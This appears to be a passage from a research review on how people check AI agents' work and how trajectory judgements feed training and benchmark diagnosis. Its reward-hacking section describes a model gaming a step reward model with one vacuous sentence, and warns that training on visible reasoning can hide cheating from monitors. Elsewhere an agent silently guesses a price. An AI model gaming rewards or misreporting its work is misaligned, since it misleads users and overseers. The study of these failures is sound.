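Developers read trajectories to repair an agent, but a user who has asked an agent to compare ticket prices only wants to know whether the answer is right. If the user has to redo the task to find out, the agent has saved them no work. Many products therefore show the agent's steps beside its answer, on the assumption that users who can read the steps will notice mistakes.

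*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this assumption, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a program for working with a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser much as a person would.

### What a user of Magentic-UI sees

*Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an open-source prototype for research on human involvement in agents' work. The user enters a task, and the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit. During the run, one panel lists the agent's actions under the steps of the plan, each with a short explanation. A second panel shows the live browser and a series of screenshots. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

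Users can take over the browser at any time, and the agent must ask for approval before an action it can't reverse. Several tasks can run at once, so users often return to a finished run they did not watch. They have the final answer, a summary and a long record.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the user and agent together failed to order the right pizza in one of nine attempts, produced a wrong list of tuna recipes in five of ten, and produced a wrong price comparison for an aquarium in ten of twelve.

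In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### The price that the agent guessed

The aquarium task asked how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save with annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium, compared with daily tickets, if they went four times in a year. The calculation is simple:

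saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket at age 5 + ticket at age 2) − price of the passes

In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. If its estimate were $5 too low, the saving would be $20 too low, even if the arithmetic were correct. To catch this, a user would have to trace the youth price back through the record and realise that the agent had never found it on a website. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

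The agent also made two choices that are harder to see, because no step announces them:

| What the agent settled | What a user would have to notice | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The day of the visit | Ticket prices change from day to day | Three participants, who each wanted a different calculation |
| The family's residence | Washington residents have their own price, behind a tick box | Two participants: the agent asked one, and the other happened to be watching |

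The agent consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington. But for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that they lived in the state. It apparently chose whichever price took fewer clicks to find. A user who reads only the list of actions can easily miss such a choice, because the list doesn't show the alternative.

Participants did not always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

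### Three ways to shorten the record

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote three kinds of summary by hand for a second study:

- **Flowchart:** the main actions, joined by arrows in the order in which they happened.
- **Citation:** a short text that justifies the answer, with underlined phrases that open annotated screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

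Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished runs. With each summary they saw two wrong answers and one correct answer, and they could always open the full record. They could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as a correct judgement on some questions.

| Summary | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
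|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

Each summary came with its own questions, which may explain some of these differences. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests why the flowchart did badly. An agent can visit the right kind of website, search it, compare the results and still read the wrong number, and the flowchart hides that mistake while making the sensible steps prominent.

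This is a reason to be cautious about the high ratings researchers gave TraceView's graphs, since a diagram can make a run feel clear without helping anyone judge it. But with the route removed altogether, some participants couldn't tell where the checklist's items fit in the run, and they went back to the full record more often with the specification than with the other summaries.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

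For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. They compared this display with one close to the ordinary Magentic-UI.

Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below follow from the published averages:

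| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
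| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the new display, but users did not catch more errors overall. The small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that users of the ordinary display had rejected. Confidence rose most among people who had just accepted a wrong answer.

With the ordinary display, people were 1.4 points less confident after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a correct one, so a rule such as "check again if you are unsure" would have led them to recheck some of the wrong answers. With the new display, that difference disappeared. A company that compared the displays by asking users how confident they felt would choose the new one without finding out how many errors users had missed.

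Catching the same errors in less time is still useful. The danger is that confident users might be less likely than doubtful ones to check the aquarium's website before paying. The study did not follow participants to that point.

The ticks may explain part of the added confidence. The researchers set them from the agent's own account of the run, so when the agent wrongly reported a requirement as met, users saw the mistake a second time as a green tick. A working product would need a model to write the checklist, and that model could add its own errors.

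Twelve participants are too few to establish how large these effects are. If the judgements were independent, equal counts of 13 in 24 would still be compatible with a true difference of nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for the added confidence in wrong answers only just excludes it.

Participants could search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so people may catch fewer errors outside a laboratory.

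### Questions with one right answer

All the questions in the third study had a fixed answer. For one, the agent had to identify which members of Apple's board had not held senior executive positions at their companies when they joined. It named only Susan Wagner, but the correct answer includes two more people. Even if every step supporting Wagner were accurate, a user would still have to consider whether the agent had left anyone out. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

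Real tasks often have no fixed correct answer. In the first study, one participant received five of six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing and considered five good enough. Other participants changed the task after seeing part of the result. An error rate from fixed questions doesn't measure how well people supervise an agent while they are still deciding what they want. It also doesn't measure whether they would stop a purchase in time, because participants in the last two studies judged only finished runs.

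Studies that ask people to look things up in a trajectory give more encouraging results. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a visual display of coding agents' runs. Participants using VibeTrace answered 95% of the study's questions about such runs correctly, compared with 76% when they read the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, a coding agent.

A reader given such questions, like those in Zhao and colleagues' AgentGUI quiz, knows what to look for, but someone deciding whether to accept an answer has to think of the question first. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the failed runs they studied contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A better display can help a person find such evidence quickly, but the aquarium users who never thought about the youth price had no reason to look for it.

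### Approving the plan and each step

Perhaps users would pay more attention if they had to take part in the run. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. The study's agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, and worked in a simulation. It first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action.

One group could only watch. A second could correct the actions, a third could edit the plan, and a fourth could do both. Each person worked through six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm. The table gives the share of correct results for three of them and the average for all six:

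| Task | Watch only | Correct actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan, faulty action) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. Close to nine in ten of the users who could edit the plan did not get a correct result, although a tutorial had explained this rule and they had a button for splitting a step. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Being able to correct actions helped, but more than three quarters of the users who could do so still got a wrong result.

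Editing also did harm in the alarm task, where the plan was already correct and people who could change it sometimes made it worse. Across the six tasks, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Many users trusted plans that looked orderly. Among those who could not edit the faulty currency plan, 80% to 89% said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. However, the study's measure of trust in plans is flawed because it counts trust as justified only if experts gave the plan full marks, whatever happened afterwards. Most users trusted the sound plan for the trip, and this counted as good judgement even though the agent then failed 94% of the time when nobody could intervene.

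He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted the outcome itself, which avoids this problem. About 65% of these judgements were right in each of the four groups. Taking part did not help people tell good results from bad ones, but it made the work more demanding and lowered their confidence. Magentic-UI's new display had raised confidence, also with little change in accuracy. People's confidence may therefore depend more on how they interact with the agent than on whether the agent is right.

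Agreeing on a plan may prevent some of an agent's errors without making people much better at catching the rest. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of supervision with 48 people on live websites. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based forms, but users' success in correcting such actions once they were visible did not improve as strongly.

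### When nothing looks wrong

An error message prompts a user to look more closely, but the aquarium estimate came with no warning. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared these situations in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people and a coding agent. Each person completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that caused a visible test to fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the tests in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants checked code rather than a trajectory, but they also had to decide whether to accept the agent's work.

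Users fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence in these cases was almost as high as when they found the defect.

Time was a better indicator. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when the defect was resolved and 5.8 minutes when it remained. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught. Asking "How carefully did you check?" may therefore be more informative than asking "How sure are you?", at least when comparing one person's answers across tasks.

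Knowing Python helped users resolve silent defects. Beginners resolved 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

A visible failure did not make participants more watchful for the rest of the session. They caught 39% of silent defects before they had seen a failed test and 40% afterwards. The effect may have been brief. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These two figures come from only 18 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

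## Using step judgements to choose training data: AgentDiagnose

Adding example criticisms to an agent's instructions had little effect in *Counsel*. Developers can also collect many verdicts and use them to train the agent's model, so that it behaves differently on tasks nobody has judged.

### Four ways to train on judgements

The simplest kind of training is imitation. The developer splits each trajectory into one example per step. Each example contains the task, the earlier steps and the current observation, and the model learns to produce the thought and action that came next. The model learns to copy mistakes as readily as good steps, so the choice of examples matters.

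Judgements can enter the training in four ways:

| Method | What people or judge models supply | What it teaches | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A score for each run | Which runs to imitate | Which steps in those runs were bad |
| Step reward model | A label for each step | Where runs go wrong | What the agent should have done instead |
| Preference pairs | The better of two possible steps | Which step to make more likely | Whether the better step is any good |
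| Imitating rewritten steps | A corrected step | What to do in this situation | Whether the correction works |

In step 3 of the bridge run, the agent noted 1937 as the opening year of Moss Bridge instead of 1942. A filter based on final answers would keep this run, and the model would learn to write the wrong note. A step label would mark the note as wrong. A preference pair could rank "Moss 1942" above "Moss 1937", and training would make the correct note more likely relative to the wrong one. But if the pair were "Moss 1937" and "Moss 1931", one would still have to be preferred even though both are wrong. A rewritten step would supply 1942 directly. Training can't use a comment in this way until a person or a model turns it into a label or a new step.

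Preference pairs for agents' steps seem to be scarce. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one set, Agent-RewardBench, which has about 1,100 pairs. They object that its judges only pick the better of two texts and do not check what each action does in a changing environment.

Models can write the corrected steps too. In *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3.1-70B explored 15 live websites, such as Amazon and GitHub, without a task. After every four actions, the model proposed a task that its actions so far might have served, then judged whether they accomplished it. If they didn't, the software dropped the run. Some of its actions suited the task badly because the model had acted before it had a task. The model therefore wrote a new action for each step, but these new actions are untested.

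The exploration of live websites produced 5,577 runs, known as NNetNav-Live. Ou and colleagues later used them to test whether AgentDiagnose could pick out the best training data.

### Five scores for a whole run

AgentDiagnose is an open-source toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University for agents that use websites. Ou and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. A judge model reads a run and scores five qualities from 1 to 4 according to written criteria. It doesn't need a reference solution. The last column shows how closely its scores matched human ratings:

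| Quality | What earns a 4 | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking and exploration | The agent notices a wrong path, goes back and tries something else | 0.39 |
| Task decomposition | It breaks the task into detailed steps that cover all of it | 0.78 |
| Observation reading | It summarises every page accurately and spots what matters | 0.62 |
| Self-verification | It checks its results against the task throughout the run | 0.56 |
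| Objective quality | The task itself is clear and has concrete criteria for success | 0.54 |

The objective quality score rates the task, not the agent. A request to find a nearby Italian restaurant with a certain price range and rating gets a high score. A request to find a text-analysis model and browse related models or papers gets a low score because it has no clear end. In one batch, about half of the tasks scored only 1 or 2.

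The judge looks for evidence in individual steps, but each score applies to the whole run. A developer who keeps a run because it scored well also keeps any bad steps in it.

Student volunteers rated 30 runs by the same criteria so that their scores could be compared with the judge's. The Pearson correlations between the two sets of scores averaged 0.57, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. With only 30 runs, the figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the backtracking correlation is about 0.03 to 0.66. Ou and colleagues don't report how well the volunteers agreed with one another, so some of the mismatch may come from vague criteria rather than from the judge.

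The volunteers and the judge both worked from the agent's reasoning and actions, and the description suggests that they did not see the web pages. If so, they could tell that the agent had summarised a page but not whether the summary was accurate.

The judge marks the backtracking score "not applicable" if an agent never takes a wrong path. Ou and colleagues do not explain how they combined the five scores or handled missing ones. If they simply added the scores, a run that went wrong and recovered would outrank one that was right from the start.

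Some properties are hard to express as a number, so AgentDiagnose also has a dashboard with several displays:

- A map places similar verbs and nouns from the agents' reasoning close together. A developer whose agent fails to set up GitLab projects can select the area around "set project" and open the runs behind it.
- A word cloud shows which phrases occur most often, and clicking one opens the matching runs.
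- A timeline shows each web page as a coloured block and each action as a dot.
- Bar charts show how many runs received each score, and the developer can open all runs within a chosen range.

One timeline shows a failed run in which the agent alternates between a login page and a search page. The agent had used the search page successfully earlier in the run, so Ou and colleagues suspect that it had trouble with the login. They did not test whether people find problems faster with these displays.

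### A gain of about eight tasks

To test the scores as a filter, Ou and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, one on all of NNetNav-Live and the other on the part that AgentDiagnose rated highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did all the scoring. People had checked the method only on the 30 runs, and the reported procedure included no manual review of the selected data.

The test was WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Murty and colleagues had used the same benchmark and the same small model, so their results provide useful context:

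| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Trained by | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 1.0% |
| All of NNetNav-Live | Ou and colleagues | 7.8% |
| Top 13% of NNetNav-Live | Ou and colleagues | 8.7% |
| All of NNetNav-Live | Murty and colleagues | 9.5% |
| Runs on WebArena's own websites | Murty and colleagues | 16.3% |

Ou and colleagues describe the subset as the top 13% of trajectories, or 6,000 of 46,000 samples, but the samples must be single steps. NNetNav-Live has only 5,577 trajectories (the *Model Card for Llama8b-NNetNav-Live* gives about 5,000), so 46,000 samples would be roughly eight steps per trajectory.

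Training on the filtered data raised the score by 0.98 percentage points, or about eight of WebArena's 812 tasks. If both models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance almost half the time. Ou and colleagues report only one training run for each model, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs.

The comparison held the base model and the benchmark constant, but it lacked a third model trained on 6,000 randomly chosen samples. NNetNav-Live may be so repetitive that any 6,000 samples would do about as well as the full set. In that case, the experiment would show that a developer can save most of the training cost, but not that AgentDiagnose's scores help select better samples.

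The model that Murty and colleagues trained on the full dataset solved more tasks than either of Ou and colleagues' models. It scored 1.7 points higher than the model Ou and colleagues trained on the same data, which is a larger difference than the effect of the filter. The two teams may have used different training settings or run the benchmark differently.

The origin of the data mattered much more. Training on runs from WebArena's own websites raised the success rate to 16.3%. But on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, the model trained on live websites did better, with 35.2% against 28.1% for the one trained on WebArena's. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from collecting runs on websites like those the agent will use than from ranking runs on other websites.

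### How a model learns from step labels

A filter uses each judgement once, to keep or drop a run. A reward model learns from the judgements and can then score runs that nobody has labelled. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two main types. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A step reward model, usually called a process reward model, estimates this for each step:

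p_t = PRM([q, x_1, …, x_{t−1}], x_t)

Here q is the task, x_t is step t, and p_t is the estimated probability that this step is correct, given the task and the steps before it. Training adjusts the model so that its estimates match the human labels. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ [ y_t ln p_t + (1 − y_t) ln(1 − p_t) ]

T is the number of labelled steps, and the sum runs over all of them. The label y_t is 1 if the annotator marked step t as correct and 0 if not, and ln is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for each step, because the other is multiplied by zero.

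Suppose a reward model gives these invented estimates for the first three steps of the bridge run:

| Step | Label y | Estimate p | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for Tarn Bridge | 1 | 0.9 | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 |
| 2. Search for Moss Bridge | 1 | 0.8 | −ln 0.8 = 0.223 |
| 3. Write "Moss 1937" | 0 | 0.3 | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 |

The loss is the average of the three contributions, about 0.228. Confident mistakes increase it most. If the model had given step 3 an estimate of 0.9, that step would contribute 2.303 and the loss would rise to 0.877.

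To compare whole runs, a developer needs one score for each. One option is to multiply the estimates, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 for these three steps. With the mistaken estimate of 0.9 for step 3, the product would be 0.648, and the run might rank above a better one.

The estimates can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reward for a step as ln p_t. The three steps would receive −0.105, −0.223 and −1.204. This reward is never positive, so each extra step lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Unless something else rewards finishing the task, a model that maximises this total does best by taking very few steps.

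### Human labels on mathematical steps

The best-known evidence for step labels comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. OpenAI released the 800,000 labels, which cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Lightman and colleagues had annotators focus on solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by their current reward model. These solutions each contain at least one mistake the model missed, so labelling them teaches the model more than labelling obviously bad ones. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

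They tested the reward model by having GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and letting the reward model choose one. With this method, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer questions from school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question, the methods compared as follows:

| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 61.3% |
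| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Step reward model | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole nine-point gap. To check, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large step reward model instead of human annotators to label them. Step labels again gave better results than outcome labels, whatever the amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference in final performance between the two on school arithmetic.

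Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't train GPT-4 to score well on it. Such training could have reinforced outputs that the reward model mistakenly scored too highly.

### Human labels on agents' steps

An agent's step can be harder to judge than a step in a proof, which is usually either valid or invalid, because a search may turn out to be useful only ten steps later. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers therefore often estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. Fan and colleagues instead had people judge the steps directly. Their dataset contains 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, including questions from HotpotQA and simulated customer service.

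Annotators gave a step +1 if it was correct and helped, −1 if it was wrong or harmful, and 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, such as opening a valid link that returned an error. After a mistake, every step that depended on it also received −1 until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. By this rule, step 4 of the bridge run would also receive −1, along with step 3. Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They could see suggestions from three models, but a separate group that labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions agreed with the final labels on 84% of the steps.

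Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning on, gave the same label as people for 81.6% of the steps. A judge that called every step correct would match roughly 60%. Gemini identified the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of the runs. The judges tended to be too generous and were worst at recognising neutral steps.

Fan and colleagues also trained a judge on the human labels from 800 of the runs, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for each label that matched the human one. On the other 200 runs, its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Always answering "correct" would have scored higher than the judge did before training, but well below what it scored afterwards.

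That is a large improvement, but the 200 test runs may not have been entirely new to the model. Each task appears in five runs, so if Fan and colleagues divided the runs at random, the model had already seen labelled attempts at almost all of the test tasks. They don't say in the main text how they divided the runs or which model they used. They also didn't train an agent with this judge, so the result shows that a model can learn to imitate human step labels, but not that an agent would benefit.

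A separate test with untrained judges suggests how step labels might help. For each GAIA question, a judge chose one of eight runs. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking judged only the outcomes, it chose a correct run 56.6% of the time. This rose to 64.2% when it also used its step labels to decide among the promising runs. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the gain was four questions. With Gemini as the judge, the gain was only one question.

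Labels of this kind still take a lot of human work. *OSReward* (2026) needed roughly 800 hours to label and check computer-use runs, even though the annotators judged only whole runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) instead records which subgoals each step aims at, whether they are feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes them. To avoid collecting step labels, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judge only for predicting the outcome correctly. The judge reasons about the steps before it gives a verdict, and the training also makes it better at checking them.

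### When training rewards the appearance of reasoning

AgentDiagnose gives the highest score for self-verification to an agent that checks its results carefully throughout the run. A judge that relies too much on what the agent writes may give high scores both to an agent that reopens a page to check a price and to one that only writes "I have checked the price". A model trained on the selected runs may then learn to write the sentence without doing the check.

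In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show how severe this can become when a step reward model supplies the only reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In one experiment, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

To find out what the reward model liked, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

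| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |
| After training, original wording | 0.641 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 total gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but because accuracy was low, it is not evidence of sound reasoning either.

A different reward model, which looked for the first wrong step, produced a more extreme result. Within 100 training steps, the small model was receiving the maximum reward of 1.0 while getting every answer wrong. It had learned to reply to each problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so the reward model found no wrong step to penalise.

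The experiment was a hard case because a model of this size can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little correct reasoning to build on, and its training did not reward right answers. The model also wrote its solutions without using tools. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar danger in other models trained on step rewards, which can learn to write "convincing but disconnected" steps that have no bearing on the final answer.

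Filtering probably carries a smaller risk, because it can only choose among existing runs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new text until something scores well. But if developers repeatedly train on the best-scoring runs, collect new runs and filter again, the pressure towards high scores accumulates.

This would also make trajectories less useful to the people who read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that training directly on a model's visible reasoning may make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. If developers read the reasoning to find how a model cheats and then change the training tasks to stop it, they may also indirectly select for models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the cheating. The paper presents both as risks and doesn't test them in agents.

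One safeguard is to reward reasoning only when the result is right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code that counts the reasoning score only if the program runs correctly. A model can't earn that reward for plausible reasoning if its code fails, but it can still attach a misleading explanation to code that works.

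*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge of steps with fixed checks that software derives from each operation's declared inputs and outputs. Persuasive text doesn't affect these checks, but they cover only what the declarations specify. For example, a check could confirm that the bridge agent gave `write_file` a path and some text, but it would pass whether the text said 1937 or 1942.

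## Explaining a lower benchmark score from many runs: Docent on Terminal-Bench

A benchmark score shows how many tasks a model solved but not why it failed the others. The reasons are in the trajectories, but a benchmark produces far more of these than anyone can read. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. The model calls totalled 2.5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or about 115,000 per run.

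Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, uses judge models to do most of this reading. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes how the lab used the tool in February to find out why the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex.

### From a collection of runs to a cited passage

A user first uploads the runs. Docent stores each run as one trajectory, or one per agent if several worked together, with metadata such as the task, model and score. It doesn't support images yet, so it can't show the judge a computer-use agent's screenshots.

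Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of operation. A query is a database command that can, for example, select the failed runs or average the scores of each model. A reading sends each row of a query's result to a judge model, along with a question in plain words. Together they can search many runs and group the results, as in this example from the documentation:

| Operation | Kind | What it does | Model calls |
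|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | Select 100 trajectories | 0 |
| 2 | Reading | Summarise the mistakes in each trajectory in one or two sentences | 100 |
| 3 | Query | Collect the 100 summaries in one row | 0 |
| 4 | Reading | Sort the summaries into 5 to 10 categories | 1 |

The last model call receives 100 short summaries instead of 100 trajectories, so everything fits into one prompt. But if a summary leaves out a mistake, the last call can't detect it. A single run that is too long for one model call needs other methods, such as those in the UK AI Security Institute's Transect.

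A user can also search for one behaviour. According to Transluce's *Search and Clustering*, the judge by default labels each run "match" or "no match" and writes an explanation with clickable citations, such as T0B49, which leads to block 49 of trajectory 0. A reader can then check a claim in seconds, although a cited passage can be real and still be misinterpreted.

Checking a category takes longer because, as Transluce points out, an operation can cite only what it received directly. In the example above, a category from operation 4 can cite a summary, which the reader has to go through to reach the trajectory.

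The judge also doesn't receive a run's metadata unless the user includes it. If a scaffold records a timeout only there, the judge has to infer why the run broke off.

### Where people's corrections enter

Some behaviours, such as cheating, are easy to recognise but hard to define. For these the judge needs a rubric, which does the job of a codebook. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* sets out how a person can write one with a language model's help:

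1. The person describes the behaviour in a sentence.
2. The model reads a sample of runs, drafts a rubric and asks about unclear cases.
3. The person answers and labels any runs that the judge got wrong.
4. The model rewrites the rubric to fit these corrections.
5. The judge applies the finished rubric to all the runs.

If the person is looking for false statements in an agent's notes, the bridge agent's "Moss 1937" is a clear match. But if the agent had corrected the date two steps later, the person would have to tell the judge whether such a run still counts, since only they know what they want to measure.

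Transluce no longer recommends this as the main workflow. Instead, a coding agent such as Claude Code writes the whole analysis as a Python script. The person reads the queries and prompts, asks for changes, and approves each reading before it runs, unless automatic approval is on. This takes less effort, but a prompt can look sensible and still produce wrong labels. Someone still has to label some runs to measure how often the judge is wrong, and Transluce lets users upload these labels for comparison.

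### Why the newer model scored lower

Both Codex models used the same scaffold on the official leaderboard. When Transluce ran the benchmark again, the gap between them grew from 6.5 to 11.4 percentage points. The team then analysed the runs from its own test:

| | GPT-5 Codex | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard score | 43.4% | 36.9% |
| Timeout rate in Transluce's test | 29% | 49% |
| Typical failure | Engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file | Timing out during a long process, such as training a model or cracking a password |

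A judge model first compared more than 100 failed runs with successful runs by the other model on the same task, and wrote a paragraph on the cause of each failure. Docent then looked for patterns across these explanations. Timeouts stood out, and the team finally checked this pattern with queries.

Terminal-Bench's system prompt doesn't mention the time limit, so an agent that starts a long password search may have chosen a strategy that would work with more time. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points. After less than an hour of analysis, Transluce concluded that the lower score "probably stems from timeout errors, not performance".

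The paired comparisons are more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The script matched every failed run on a task with the same successful run, so one unusual success could influence several explanations. Tasks that neither model solved produced no pairs. Transluce warns in its documentation that a language model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference, even an invalid one.

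Choosing tasks by their results adds to this problem. Transluce's current instructions for comparing two models start with the tasks where the newer one did worse on average. Suppose two equally good models each attempt all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks five times, with a 50% chance of success on every attempt. The newer model will do worse on about 34 tasks by luck alone, and a judge may invent a reason for each of them.

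The timeout rates are more reliable because they come from counting, but they don't show that timeouts caused the gap. GPT-5.1 Codex's timeout rate was 20 points higher than its predecessor's. If all timed-out runs failed, it would have had to solve 57% of the extra timed-out runs to make up 11.4 points, which is possible but can't be determined from the timeout rates.

### What the seven-point lead leaves open

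The 7-point lead may not mean that the newer model is better when time is not a problem, because removing the tasks with timeouts changes the test. The remaining tasks are probably quicker, and there are few of them. If every task had the same number of attempts, a timeout rate of 49% means that GPT-5.1 Codex avoided timeouts altogether on at most 45 of the 89 tasks. A 7-point lead on 45 tasks amounts to about three tasks.

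The following invented results for 100 tasks, with one attempt per model, reproduce the published timeout rates, the overall gap and the lead (after rounding):

| Tasks | Number | Solved by GPT-5 Codex | Solved by GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model times out | 42 | 26 (62%) | 29 (69%) |
| Only GPT-5.1 Codex times out | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| Only GPT-5 Codex times out | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Both time out | 20 | 0 | 0 |
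| **All tasks** | **100** | **43** | **32** |

Suppose both models had more time, and GPT-5 Codex solved 4 of the 9 tasks in the third row, while neither model solved any of the 20 in the fourth. If GPT-5.1 Codex had been slow but on the right track, it might solve 20 of the 29 tasks in the second row and lead 52 to 47. If it had been stuck, it might solve only 2 of them and trail 34 to 47. The lead on the first 42 tasks is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which case is true.

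The filter can also favour a persistent model. Suppose that when GPT-5.1 Codex can't solve a task, it keeps working until it reaches the limit, as Devstral Small did in the Graphectory study, while GPT-5 Codex gives up early and submits a wrong answer. The filter would then remove tasks that were too hard for GPT-5.1 Codex but keep many that were too hard for GPT-5 Codex.

### The experiment that would settle it

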